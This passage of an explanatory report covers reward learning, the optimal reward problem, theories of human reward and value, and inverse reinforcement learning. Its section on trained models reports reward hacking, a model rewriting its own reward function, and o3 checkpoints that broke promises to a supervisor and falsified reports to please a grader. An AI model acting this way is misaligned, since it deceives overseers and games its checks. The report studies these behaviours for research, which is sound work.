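In that experiment, a simulated bird searches three dead-end corridors for a worm. When it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird sees the worm only when standing on it, and it plans as though what it sees were the complete state, so it cannot consider which corridors it has just checked. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The internal reward adds a novelty bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. Repeating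 an action immediately earns no bonus, and repeating one last taken ten steps ago earns 0.9. The researchers searched for the best weights on eating and novelty, then averaged the results over 200 runs of 200,000 steps.

| Agent | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms per step | Steps per worm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0 | 0 | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Designer's own reward | 1 | 0 | 0.0000086 | 116,000 |
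| Best internal reward | 0.147 | 0.989 | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Unbounded, remembers where it has looked | – | – | 0.1153 | 9 |

The bird that shared its designer's objective ate fewer than two worms in a typical run, far fewer than a bird acting at random. Presumably it kept returning to where it had once found a worm, but no new worm could appear there until it had eaten the existing one, which was somewhere else. The bird with the best internal reward ate about 65% as many worms as the unbounded bird. Under that internal reward, taking an action it had not taken for ten steps was worth about six times as much as eating a worm.

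The advantage disappears at both extremes of ability. In another experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. With no planning at all, it acted at random whatever its reward. With eight or more steps, it could plan a route to the worm from anywhere, and the designer's reward already produced the best behaviour. At depths in between, the internal reward helped, sometimes at least as much as two extra steps of planning would have. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never needs an internal reward that differs from the designer's.

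The best internal reward depends on the agent's limits, so improving an agent can make its existing reward unsuitable. A reward that suited a forgetful bird could lead a smarter one to seek novelty when it should be eating worms. The method also requires a known objective. The researchers could compare thousands of reward functions because they could count worms, but a principal's utility is rarely so easy to measure.

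### Sugar, goals and basic value

Natural selection is in a similar position to the bird's designer. Organisms cannot observe their lifetime reproductive success, so they cannot pursue it directly. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) applies the optimal reward problem to this case. Sotala expects evolution to favour organisms that find adaptive activities rewarding, which would explain why people like high-calorie food. This leaves open what people themselves are trying to achieve, since few want as many descendants as possible.

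de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, asks what, if anything, the reward function corresponds to in a person. In the usual models, reward has two jobs. One is to teach. In temporal-difference learning, an agent in state s receives a reward r, arrives in state s′ and corrects its estimate of the value of s by

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

Suppose a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese with a reward of 1, having expected nothing. Ignoring discounting and the learning rate, the prediction error δ is 1, and the sound becomes more valuable to the mouse. Schultz, Dayan and Montague argued in 1997 that dopamine activity encodes this error. A reward signal used for this kind of learning in people should be simple enough for the brain to generate innately. Reward is also meant to be what the agent is ultimately trying to get, but many of the things people try to get are not simple.

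Nativism holds that human reward consists of innate signals triggered by things like food, sex and bodily harm. This fits reward's role in teaching very well. But it implies that people do science or love their children only as a means to more such signals. The view that people pursue only pleasure faces a similar, familiar objection. Nativism also implies that the ideal life would be spent wireheading. Yet people tend to see compulsive phone scrolling, a mild form of wireheading, as a problem, and can sometimes resist it.

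A nativist might borrow Sotala's definition of human values as concepts that abstract over situations where a person has received rewards, and that the person then values for their own sake. Science and love can count as values under this definition. But a nativist who adopts it must give up the claim that the reward signal is the aim, because the signal has only shaped what the person cares about.

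The goal-based view defines reward as the satisfaction of whatever a person wants for its own sake, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. This fits how people ordinarily explain actions, by beliefs and desires, but it has trouble explaining where the goals come from. If people learn their goals, they must already have been learning to get more of something, and on this view that something is the satisfaction of a terminal goal, so learning one goal requires an earlier one. A few innate goals could stop the regress, but they would probably look much like the food and sex that nativists count as rewards. Proving a theorem is also not much like consuming calories as a signal for updating the brain's estimates.

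De Font-Reaulx's own proposal, evidentialism, holds that an agent's aim is a hidden quantity called basic value, and that the innate signals it learns from are evidence about that quantity. The proposal is modeled on perception, in which the brain uses light on the retina to estimate how far away an object is. The agent can also revise its estimate of basic value directly, through reflection. For example, someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even before taking a bite.

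The formal version changes the Markov decision process in one place. A hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of moving from s to s′ by action a. After each step the agent receives an observation o, whose probability is P(o | s, a, s′, θ), and updates its beliefs b(θ) by Bayes' rule. Its estimate of the value of a state is

V(s) = Σ_θ b(θ) × V*_θ(s)

where V*_θ(s) is the value of the state if θ is correct and the agent acts optimally. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which the signal always equals basic value. The structure is close to that of value reinforcement learning, except that the agent is uncertain about its own aim instead of a principal's.

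The agent doesn't need to do any Bayesian calculation. It can put o in the place of r in the temporal-difference formula, and if it keeps a separate estimate for every state, the estimates will converge on the right values provided the signal is correct on average:

E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ*(s, a, s′)

Here θ* is the true parameter. Suppose porridge has a basic value of 0.6, and its taste gives a signal of 0.4 on half of mornings and 0.8 on the other half. The errors cancel out and the estimate settles around 0.6. Now suppose a doughnut has a basic value of 0.1 but always gives a signal of 0.9. The estimate settles at 0.9, and eating more doughnuts will never correct it. De Font-Reaulx describes this failure case, in which the target is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar.

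A Bayesian agent can avoid the mistake if it knows that the signal responds to sugar whatever θ is, because the 0.9 then carries no more information than the 1 from the taped feedback button. De Font-Reaulx claims that a rational evidentialist agent would not wirehead, because it would be producing misleading evidence about its own target. That claim depends on the same condition, since the unconstrained value reinforcement learner treated reward as evidence and still taped the button. De Font-Reaulx compares a manufactured signal to an optical illusion, which people can discount only once they know its source.

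It is also unclear what makes healthy eating the person's target. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. This definition avoids any commitment to objective values. A man called Kurt can optimise for holiness even if nothing in the world is holy. But if a lifetime of sugar signals has taught someone to want doughnuts, and no experience has taught them otherwise, the quantity regulating their motivation seems to be sweetness. The formal model avoids this problem by stipulating θ*. For a real person, one would need some independent way to determine θ*.

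If the evidential reading is right, it affects how cautious an agent should be. In a forum comment, paul dfr argues that an agent unsure whether its reward signal is accurate has reason to avoid irreversible actions, because it may later learn that what it thought was valuable is not. An agent whose aim is the signal itself would not have this reason for caution.

Some of what a person values may not appear in any reward or estimate of value. Aronowitz's *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* describes Masha, an atheist who grew up in an observant Jewish household. She no longer cares about keeping meat and dairy apart, but she still plans lunch by asking herself whether to have meat or dairy, and she still divides her week into Shabbat and the rest. A person who asked "spicy or not?" might end up with a different meal. Aronowitz concludes that Masha retains some of her old values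 in the way she divides up her options. In an MDP, that division is the choice of states and actions, so a learner that fixed these in advance and then fitted a reward function would miss those values.

### Do people discover their values?

Wentworth and Lorell take a position close to evidentialism in an essay arguing that *reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values*. They claim that the human brain models the world as though "our values" existed and tries to learn about them as it learns about anything else. They add that this doesn't show that such values exist. A program that modeled its input as a simulated world of gliders and oscillators would try to locate the gliders, even if the input came from a webcam in someone's flat.

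The main example is a person who feels disgust at the thought of eating escamoles, a dish of ant larvae. The disgust could come from a hardwired aversion to insects or from the person's values. Since the person knows they have the aversion, the disgust is weaker evidence about their values. Statisticians call this explaining away. Suppose each cause has a 50% chance of being present, independently of the other, and either is enough to produce disgust. The person should put the chance that the dish conflicts with their values at 0.5/0.75, or 67%, after feeling disgusted, and return to 50% after learning that the aversion is present.

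One commenter on the essay rejects the idea that people discover values they already had. Someone who tries escamoles learns what escamoles are like, but it makes little sense to ask whether they liked them all along. Similarly, if a teenager devotes himself to a cause and later finds it embarrassing, his values have changed.

Wentworth and Lorell's position partly allows for this. In the discussion, one of them compares values to a computer-generated apple on a television. The apple exists nowhere else, but a viewer can still learn where its spots are. If half the screen turns blue, the viewer blames the television, but if the apple slowly turns into a different one, the viewer says the apple has changed. Likewise, a lasting shift in someone's rewards could be a change in their values, and a brief disturbance could be a fault in the signal.

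It is hard to tell a distorted reward signal from a change in what the person values. Another commenter imagines someone who loves singing but finds it meaningless while ill. The illness may be interfering with the reward signal, or the person may value singing only when healthy. The commenter sees no principled way to choose, because there is nothing external to check the signal against, as there is with a real apple. This matters for De Font-Reaulx's convergence results, which assume that θ* stays fixed while the agent learns. If θ* drifts, an agent that gives equal weight to evidence from every year of someone's life will serve a blend of the person's past and present values.

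A third commenter suggests asking whether the person would approve of the process that changed them. People often accept changes that come from experience and reflection and reject those that come from mind control or a potent drug. This test is more useful for a machine, which could examine how a preference arose without first deciding whether the person discovered it. It helps less with the singer, who may have no view of the process. A later part of the report discusses people who are still learning what they want.

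### Does a trained model want its reward?

Everyone so far has assumed that an artificial agent, at least, pursues the reward its designer gives it. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes this for agents trained by policy-gradient methods, which adjust a neural network's behaviour directly. In the simplest case, the adjustment after each action is

change in parameters = learning rate × reward × ∇ log π(a | s)

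The last term is the direction in parameter space that makes action a more likely in state s. A positive reward moves the network's parameters in that direction. Reward is part of the formula that updates the network here, whereas Everitt and Hutter's RL agent has reward in the formula it uses to choose actions. The network being updated may not represent reward at all.

Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever led to the reward, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later the robot learns that it could press the button itself, but Turner sees no reason why it should. Its past rewards reinforced thoughts about rubbish, and a robot that cares about rubbish can foresee that pressing the button would train it to care about the button instead.

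Theorems that guarantee convergence to the policy with the highest reward assume that the agent explores everything. Under that assumption, Turner notes, a person would eventually have to cross the world to try a sufficiently rewarding drug. Turner also rejects the argument that training must produce reward maximisers because it selects for high reward. Evolution selected for reproductive fitness, yet it produced people who use contraception. If reward always comes from reaching a red goal, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things.

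Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that these policies will not do equally well for long. Real reward functions contain mistakes, and whenever a grader rewards something other than the completed task, a policy that aims at reward will outscore one that aims at the task. Training should then favour the policy that aims at reward. The researcher Steven Byrnes replied that an agent might come to care about the task first and, once it understood its situation, avoid the experiences that would change what it cares about. That seems plausible when the reward is wrong only in rare cases that the agent can avoid, but less so when the grader is always slightly wrong.

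*Two notions of a goal*, a reply to Turner's essay, accepts that trained agents usually pursue things other than reward. It argues that reward is still a goal in another sense, as the measure of success by which agents learn what to pursue. An agent that keeps learning has to choose between acting on what it knows and finding out what is more rewarding, and it needs a common measure to compare the two. The argument is weaker for a model whose training has ended, because such a model no longer receives rewards.

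In a later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner points out that models caught cheating typically find an unintended way to pass a test, such as writing the expected answers into their code, and rarely go after the reward itself. In one Anthropic experiment that tried to lead a model to rewrite its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But Turner also withdraws an argument from 2022, because a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins and so can already have thoughts about reward for training to reinforce. He adds that different motives can produce the same behaviour, and that nobody had a reliable test to tell them apart.

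Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, devised a test for reward-seeking. If a model seeks what its grader rewards, changing its beliefs about the grader should change its behaviour. They fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts describing, for instance, a grader that favours list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python. They used fine-tuning because describing the grader in a prompt might have made the models suspicious.

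A model that then writes more comprehensions may be trying to please the grader, but it may also have inferred that users like them. The documents therefore set the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want ordinary loops, and another copy learns the reverse. The grader gap is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't − rate when users want them and the grader doesn't

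*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* applies this to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. It uses three matters of coding style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Covering six pairs of authorities in both directions for each matter of style took 36 fine-tuned models per version, all tested on 14 sets of coding tasks. The average gap in the grader's favour over each of the other three authorities rose from the early versions to the late ones, while the gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others, including one built from realistic programming exercises.

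The next experiment had more at stake than style. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool, but it could complete its task only by breaking that promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other set, the two preferences are swapped.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader rewards completion | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty | Difference |
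|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change in beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and by about 68 in the late one. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

Later versions might absorb the documents better, which would amplify any preference for the grader they already had. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found that none adequately accounts for the rise. They also tried the method on models whose leanings they knew more about. On gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the average gap on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after another group's training taught it to cheat on coding tests. On the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, similar training raised the gap from 2 to 15 points. The method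 did less well on a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The o3 result comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, so it is unclear how far it generalises.

The experiment makes it hard to argue that reward only shapes a model's habits. The late version of o3 acted on what it believed about the grader, even against the people who built it, and this tendency grew during ordinary training, as Christiano's argument would predict. The experiment does not show that o3 is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, which would require it to prefer reward without a completed task to a completed task without reward, because the dishonest choice in the promise test both completed the task and pleased the grader. The method also does not distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it for some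 further purpose, such as avoiding modification.

The more pressing difficulty for developers is that training against bad behaviour, their usual remedy, may not work. A model that breaks promises to score well with its grader may learn only that the grader now penalises broken promises, and keep breaking them when it predicts that it won't be graded.

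## Inverse reinforcement learning and the reward that explains behaviour

Højmark and colleagues inferred what o3 was after by changing its beliefs about its grader and watching what it did. Inverse reinforcement learning asks the same question about people. The reward is whatever the observed person is maximising in their own life. If someone goes to the café every morning, the reward is theirs, and it describes how much they like coffee, walking and staying in. (A robot that adopts this reward as its own may end up wanting the coffee for itself, a problem that assistance games address.)

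To infer a person's reward from their behaviour, the researcher has to assume a rule that links the two. The simplest rule is that the person always acts optimally.

### Rewards that make a policy optimal

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives the exact condition for a reward that depends only on the state. Write R for the list of rewards, one per state, and P_a for the table of transition probabilities under action a. Suppose the person always takes action 1. The values of the states then satisfy V = R + γP₁V, where γ is the discount factor, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Action 1 is optimal if, from every state, it leads on average to states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. Substituting for V gives

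(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

The immediate reward is the same whichever action the person takes, so it cancels when the actions are compared, as the derivation in Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows.

Take the walk to the café from the first section, with the same actions and discount factor, but suppose that a person who reaches the café stays there and collects its reward at every step. The condition for "always go on" comes down to two inequalities:

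R(home) ≤ 0.1 × R(street) + 0.9 × R(café)

R(home) + 0.9 × R(street) ≤ 1.9 × R(café)

A reward of 1 for the café and 0 elsewhere satisfies both. So does any constant reward, including zero, because it makes every policy optimal. A reward of 2 for the street, 1 for the café and 0 for home also works. Someone with that reward function enjoys the street twice as much as the café but still goes into the café, because the only way to return to the street is through home.

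If the reward can depend on the action, the behaviour has an even simpler explanation. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that one can always give a positive reward to whatever the person does and zero to everything else.

Ng and Russell choose the candidate reward under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the largest margin, which is a linear programming problem if rewards are bounded. With bounds of −1 and 1, and the margins at home and in the street added together, the best choice is 1 for the café and −1 for both home and street. The method rules out the zero reward, but the reward it selects implies that the person dislikes being at home, and nothing they did suggests that.

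### The soft model in machine learning and economics

Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that the person maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable their choices are. With β as the rationality parameter from the first section, the model is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × expected V(s′)

V(s) = (1/β) × log Σₐ exp(β × Q(s, a))

P(a | s) = exp(β × (Q(s, a) − V(s)))

The last line is the Boltzmann rule with the soft action value Q as its score. V is a smoothed maximum of the action values and approaches the ordinary maximum as β grows.

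Now suppose the coffee drinker can walk or drive to the café. Walking gives a reward of 0 and leads to the street, where the only action is to enter the café, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the trip. Driving leads directly to the café, gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the trip. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a β of 1, the soft action values are 0.9 for walking and 0.5 for driving, so the person walks on 60% of mornings. The value of being at home is log(e^0.9 + e^0.5), or about 1.41, which exceeds both action values because it includes the entropy bonus.

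Economists get the same numbers without any bonus. Their dynamic discrete choice models apply the hidden extra utilities from the first section to a series of decisions, with new extras at each step. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if the extras are independent Gumbel draws with mean zero and scale 1, the equations are identical to those of maximum-entropy IRL with β = 1. The 1.41 is then what the person can expect from choosing the better option after seeing that morning's extras. Because the equations are identical, even an unlimited record of states and actions can't distinguish someone with private reasons from someone who likes variety.

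Economists treat the reward as a utility that explains choices, and they use it to predict choices under conditions that have never occurred. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been among the world's highest and has hardly varied, so researchers cannot learn the effect of a lower tax directly from past data. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danes want from cars and simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher petrol tax could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon emissions.

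The classic way to fit such a model is to guess a reward function, solve for the choice probabilities it implies, compare them with the recorded choices and adjust the guess. Another approach chooses the reward that makes the recorded behaviour fall least short of the best policy, counting the entropy bonus. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with unlimited data this gives the same answer as choosing the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. IRL also works at a large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, which improved the quality of suggested routes by 16–24%.

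The soft model can recover more about the reward than the optimal one because how often a person chooses the worse option depends on how much worse it is. Someone who always chose the best option would walk every morning, and an observer would learn only that walking beats driving. If the person walks on 60% of mornings, an observer who knows β can infer the size of the difference from the log odds, log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4.

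### What behaviour leaves open

That is still one number, and there are three rewards to find: for walking, driving and entering the café. Cao and colleagues prove that this kind of gap is unavoidable. Take any behaviour in which every action has some chance of happening, and choose any numbers v(s) at all as the person's values for the states. Exactly one reward function then produces both that behaviour and those values:

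r(s, a) = (1/β) × log P(a | s) + v(s) − γ × expected v(s′)

With n states and k actions in each, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so behaviour supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. The remaining n numbers are the values of the states, which behaviour in a single environment does not determine.

The reward functions that fit are related by potential shaping. A potential, Φ, assigns a number to each state, with zero for any state that ends the process. The shaped reward is

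r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping adds a state's potential to the person's reward when they enter the state and subtracts it when they leave. Over any complete trip, these amounts cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every choice the person makes there.

Suppose the street has a potential of 5 and everywhere else has 0. The reward for setting off on foot becomes 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the reward for entering the café from the street becomes 1 − 5 = −4. The return from walking is 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9, as before. The return from driving is still 0.5, so the person still walks on 60% of mornings. The new reward implies that the person loves setting off but hates arriving at the café, and more observations in the same street could not refute it.

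Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, find the same ambiguity when people apply the Boltzmann rule to ordinary action values instead of soft ones. They also allow the reward to depend on where an action leads. This adds a second ambiguity, because moving reward between an action's possible outcomes doesn't change behaviour as long as the action's expected reward stays the same.

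Setting every v(s) to zero gives another candidate reward, the logarithm of the choice probabilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from this candidate. Its method first estimates how often the person takes each action, then computes a reward from those estimates. With no further assumptions, the person's "reward" is log 0.6, or about −0.51, for walking and log 0.4, or about −0.91, for driving, which is little more than the person's behaviour described on a log scale.

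The description is enough for some purposes. The same paper proves that any reward function that fits the behaviour gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, provided that the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. An agent could therefore use the log-probabilities to work out that always walking is better than walking on 60% of mornings. More generally, Skalse and colleagues treat ambiguity as harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same answer to the question being asked.

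### Closing the street

IRL is supposed to do more than that. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship learning*, say that all of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". In the first section's example, a desire for coffee still applied after a street closed, but a policy of walking down that street did not. Whether a learned reward still applies when circumstances change depends on which of the candidate rewards the learner has.

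Suppose roadworks close the street, so that walking leaves the person at home. Under the person's own reward, walking is now worth 0 however often they try, so the best choice is to drive, which is worth 0.5. An agent with the shaped reward gets 4.5 each time it sets off on foot, and it never receives the later deduction that would offset this because it never reaches the street. Trying to walk forever is worth 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45, so the agent never drives and never gets to the café.

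| Reward function | Walk | Drive | Enter café | Mornings walked, street open | Street closed: walk for ever | Street closed: drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shaped, with a potential of 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | −4 | 60% | 45 | 0.5 |
| Log-probabilities | −0.51 | −0.91 | 0 | 60% | −5.1 | −0.91 |
| Walking and entering set to 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | 60% | 0 | −0.4 |

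Any potential above about 0.056 on the street, not just 5, causes the error by making walking at the barrier look better than driving. The log-probabilities lead to the right choice here only by luck.

Recording where each action leads does not guarantee that the learner avoids the problem. No walk ended at home before the roadworks, so behaviour does not constrain the reward for a walk that starts and ends there, and Skalse and colleagues' second freedom allows it to be anything. The value the learner assigns depends on how its designers chose to represent the reward. If the learner had stored the shaping formula itself, the formula would give 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 for this walk, and the agent would drive.

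Economists usually resolve the ambiguity by assuming the reward of one action in each state, often zero for doing nothing or keeping to the status quo. The last row of the table assumes zero reward for walking and for entering the café. This gives a unique reward function that fits the data perfectly, but after the closure it leads to walking at the barrier, because driving appears to have a reward of −0.4. The assumption would be harmless if the street stayed open, but it has to be true to predict behaviour under new conditions. Here it is false, because entering the café really has a reward of 1.

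Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, ask what to do when no further information is available. Many methods in effect pick any reward that fits. A more cautious method guards against the worst case, and a third kind minimises the average loss over all the candidates. Lazzati and Metelli favour averaging, but the street's potential could as easily be 5 million as 5, so an average exists only after someone sets limits on the rewards. They show that one popular choice, giving equal weight to every reward function with values between −1 and 1, favours some policies over others before any data arrive, and they propose limits that avoid this. Averaging seems a sensible way to act when the true reward is unknown, but it adds no information about that reward, and the average may not match anyone's actual reward.

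So a learned reward transfers only if something has separated what the person gets now from what they expect later. Explaining their behaviour well doesn't separate the two, because every row of the table explains it equally well.

### More environments and more people

Observing a person in a second environment can help identify their reward function. Cao and colleagues prove that if two people share a reward function but face different transitions or have different discount factors, their behaviour usually identifies the reward up to an added constant. This requires the two environments to differ enough that no other reward function explains the behaviour in both.

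Suppose the coffee drinker has an impatient neighbour with the same tastes and a discount factor of 0.5. Walking and driving are both worth 0.5 to the neighbour under the true reward, so the neighbour should walk half the time. Walking is worth 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 under the shaped reward, so the neighbour should walk 88% of the time. Watching the neighbour for a few weeks would rule out the shaped reward.

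It would not rule out every mistake. Adding 5 to the rewards for both walking and driving would change neither person's behaviour, because both actions leave home for good. After the closure, that reward function makes walking at the barrier worth 50 and driving worth 5.5. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the general problem. If some potential in the first environment and some potential in the second lead to the same shaped reward, observing both environments cannot distinguish that reward from the true one. Here, a potential of −5 at home produces the same shaped reward in both environments.

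The most useful second environment in this example is the one with the street closed. Records from before and after the closure determine the reward up to a shift that affects none of the person's choices while their discount factor stays at 0.9. This is a little discouraging, since the purpose of learning the reward was to predict people's behaviour before anyone had observed it.

Learning is much faster when the environments are chosen deliberately. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) splits a person's reward into an intrinsic part, which applies to everything they do, and a known part specific to the current task. When someone parks a car, the task is to get into the space, but they also care about not boxing in the neighbours. The agent has to learn the intrinsic part.

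If the agent can choose the tasks, it can find the person's rewards by binary search. In each state, the person can either stay forever or move to a reference state whose reward is 0. The agent attaches a known bonus or penalty to staying. If the person stays despite a penalty of 0.5, the state must be worth at least 0.5 to them, and the next task can use a penalty of 0.75. When intrinsic rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find each one to within 0.01. Each demonstration tests every state at once, so a larger environment does not need more demonstrations. Because the bonuses and penalties have known sizes, the search also determines the scale of the reward. Only an added constant remains unknown, and it does not affect behaviour in any task.

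Few people would agree to have their lives arranged as a series of experiments, so Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. The agent proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal falls short by more than some tolerance ε, which counts as a mistake. The agent keeps track of the region of reward functions that could still be right and acts on the one at its centre. Each mistake lets it cut away one side of the region. However many tasks arrive, the agent makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, where d is the number of quantities to learn.

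The agent may never identify the reward in this setting, because if the same task keeps recurring, it can just copy the first demonstration. This is a good reason to count surprises instead of errors in the reward. But the guarantee assumes that the person demonstrates optimal behaviour, and it covers the number of mistakes but not their severity, so it offers little reassurance if one of them is irreversible.

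Under the soft model, two people with the same reward, discount factor and surroundings behave in the same way, so observing the second only makes the estimate more precise. People of differing skill can add more information. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume that the researcher knows an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the optimal policy. Each limit excludes some reward functions, so the set that remains can only shrink as demonstrators are added. If the demonstrators vary enough, this set can approach the one an optimal demonstrator would give, even if none of them is close to optimal. A constant reward is never excluded, because every policy is optimal under it.

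### Miriam's flu vaccine

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that IRL confuses reward with value. In the paper's example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine because she doesn't want flu. An IRL agent watching her might naturally infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. It would then misunderstand Miriam and also fail to infer that she values being free of flu.

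He separates the two quantities with a formula. The value of an outcome o is its intrinsic reward plus the difference it makes to other outcomes the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Suppose flu is worth −10 to Miriam and the nuisance of the injection −0.5, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk of flu from 20% to 5%. The impact is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, so being vaccinated has a reward of −0.5 and a value of 1. With a β of 1, she gets the vaccine in 73% of years. According to de Font-Reaulx, IRL recovers the value of 1 as her reward.

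This is correct if flu is missing from the model. When the only states are "vaccinated" and "unvaccinated", the model can only assign the reward of 1 to vaccination itself. Suppose Miriam then learns that she has become immune. Now only the nuisance matters to her, so the chance that she gets the vaccine falls to 38%, but the fitted reward still predicts 73%.

The objection also holds if the model includes flu but leaves out what Miriam believes about it. Perhaps this year's vaccine doesn't work against this year's strain, and she doesn't know this. A researcher who uses the true probabilities will find that avoiding flu cannot explain her choice, and will again conclude that she likes injections. The section after next discusses people with mistaken beliefs.

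The objection fails as a criticism of the formalism if the model includes flu, the vaccine's effect on it and Miriam's beliefs about that effect. IRL then has a reward for having flu and a separate value for being vaccinated, and the equation for Q connects them in much the same way as de Font-Reaulx's formula does. He concedes this when he says that world models in model-based reinforcement learning provide the basic tools for representing such relations. The criticism fits better with methods that treat the person as myopic, because reward and value are the same for someone who chooses by immediate reward alone. Cao and colleagues point out that many versions of maximum-entropy IRL tacitly make this assumption.

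A full model can still give the wrong answer. One that gives the injection a reward of 1 and flu a reward of 0 also predicts 73%. It rewards Miriam in advance for the flu she expects to avoid, just as the shaped reward rewarded the coffee drinker for setting off for the café. De Font-Reaulx presents the confusion of reward with value as a mistake in how researchers represent people, but the ambiguity of behaviour in a single environment is also an inability to tell reward from value.

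The researcher can again solve this by looking at a second situation. If β is 1, the log-odds of her getting the vaccine are 1 when it cuts her risk by 15 percentage points and −0.5 when she is already immune. Dividing the difference, 1.5, by 0.15 gives 10 for how bad she thinks flu is, and the −0.5 is the nuisance of the injection. Both numbers are correct, and two situations were enough because the model already included the relationship between vaccination and flu.

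### Values that nobody has shown

De Font-Reaulx is more concerned with outcomes that never come up. For example, he would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom, but his behaviour has never shown this because he has never found one there. Cao and colleagues note that IRL can't identify the reward of a state that the person never reaches. An agent more powerful than people could bring about many such states, so de Font-Reaulx considers this "value generalization problem" more serious for more capable agents.

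Statistics about other people help in some domains. Spotify can predict whether someone will like a band they have never heard, because many similar listeners have heard it. This doesn't work for a new technology or a new kind of disaster, because there are no previous cases to learn from.

De Font-Reaulx's solution is to infer values from other values. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because it would threaten the cousin's health, which the cousin presumably values. In the notation above, if a sting is worth −20 and a scorpion in the room raises the chance of one by 10 percentage points, the scorpion's impact is −2. This inference does not require observing how the cousin behaves around scorpions. De Font-Reaulx thinks that people's attitudes to large catastrophes should be easy to infer in the same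 way, since a catastrophe would destroy so much that they already value.

That seems right for the sign of the answer, but less so for its size, because other values supply only the second of the formula's two terms. If the cousin keeps scorpions as pets, or finds them so repulsive that the sting hardly matters, the intrinsic reward of having one in the room is large, and it can't be inferred from the cousin's concern for health. People may care about a new kind of outcome mostly for its own sake.

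The inference also carries forward any error in the rewards it starts from. An agent that has accounted for Miriam's dislike of flu in the reward for the injection, and given flu itself a reward of 0, would conclude that she wouldn't mind catching a similar disease with no vaccine.

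## Reward models fitted to human judgements

People can judge things they have never experienced and could not do themselves, so their judgements can supply evidence where there is no behaviour to observe. For example, a researcher can show de Font-Reaulx one video of a robot letting a scorpion into his bedroom and another of the robot carrying it out, and ask which he prefers, without waiting for a scorpion to appear there.

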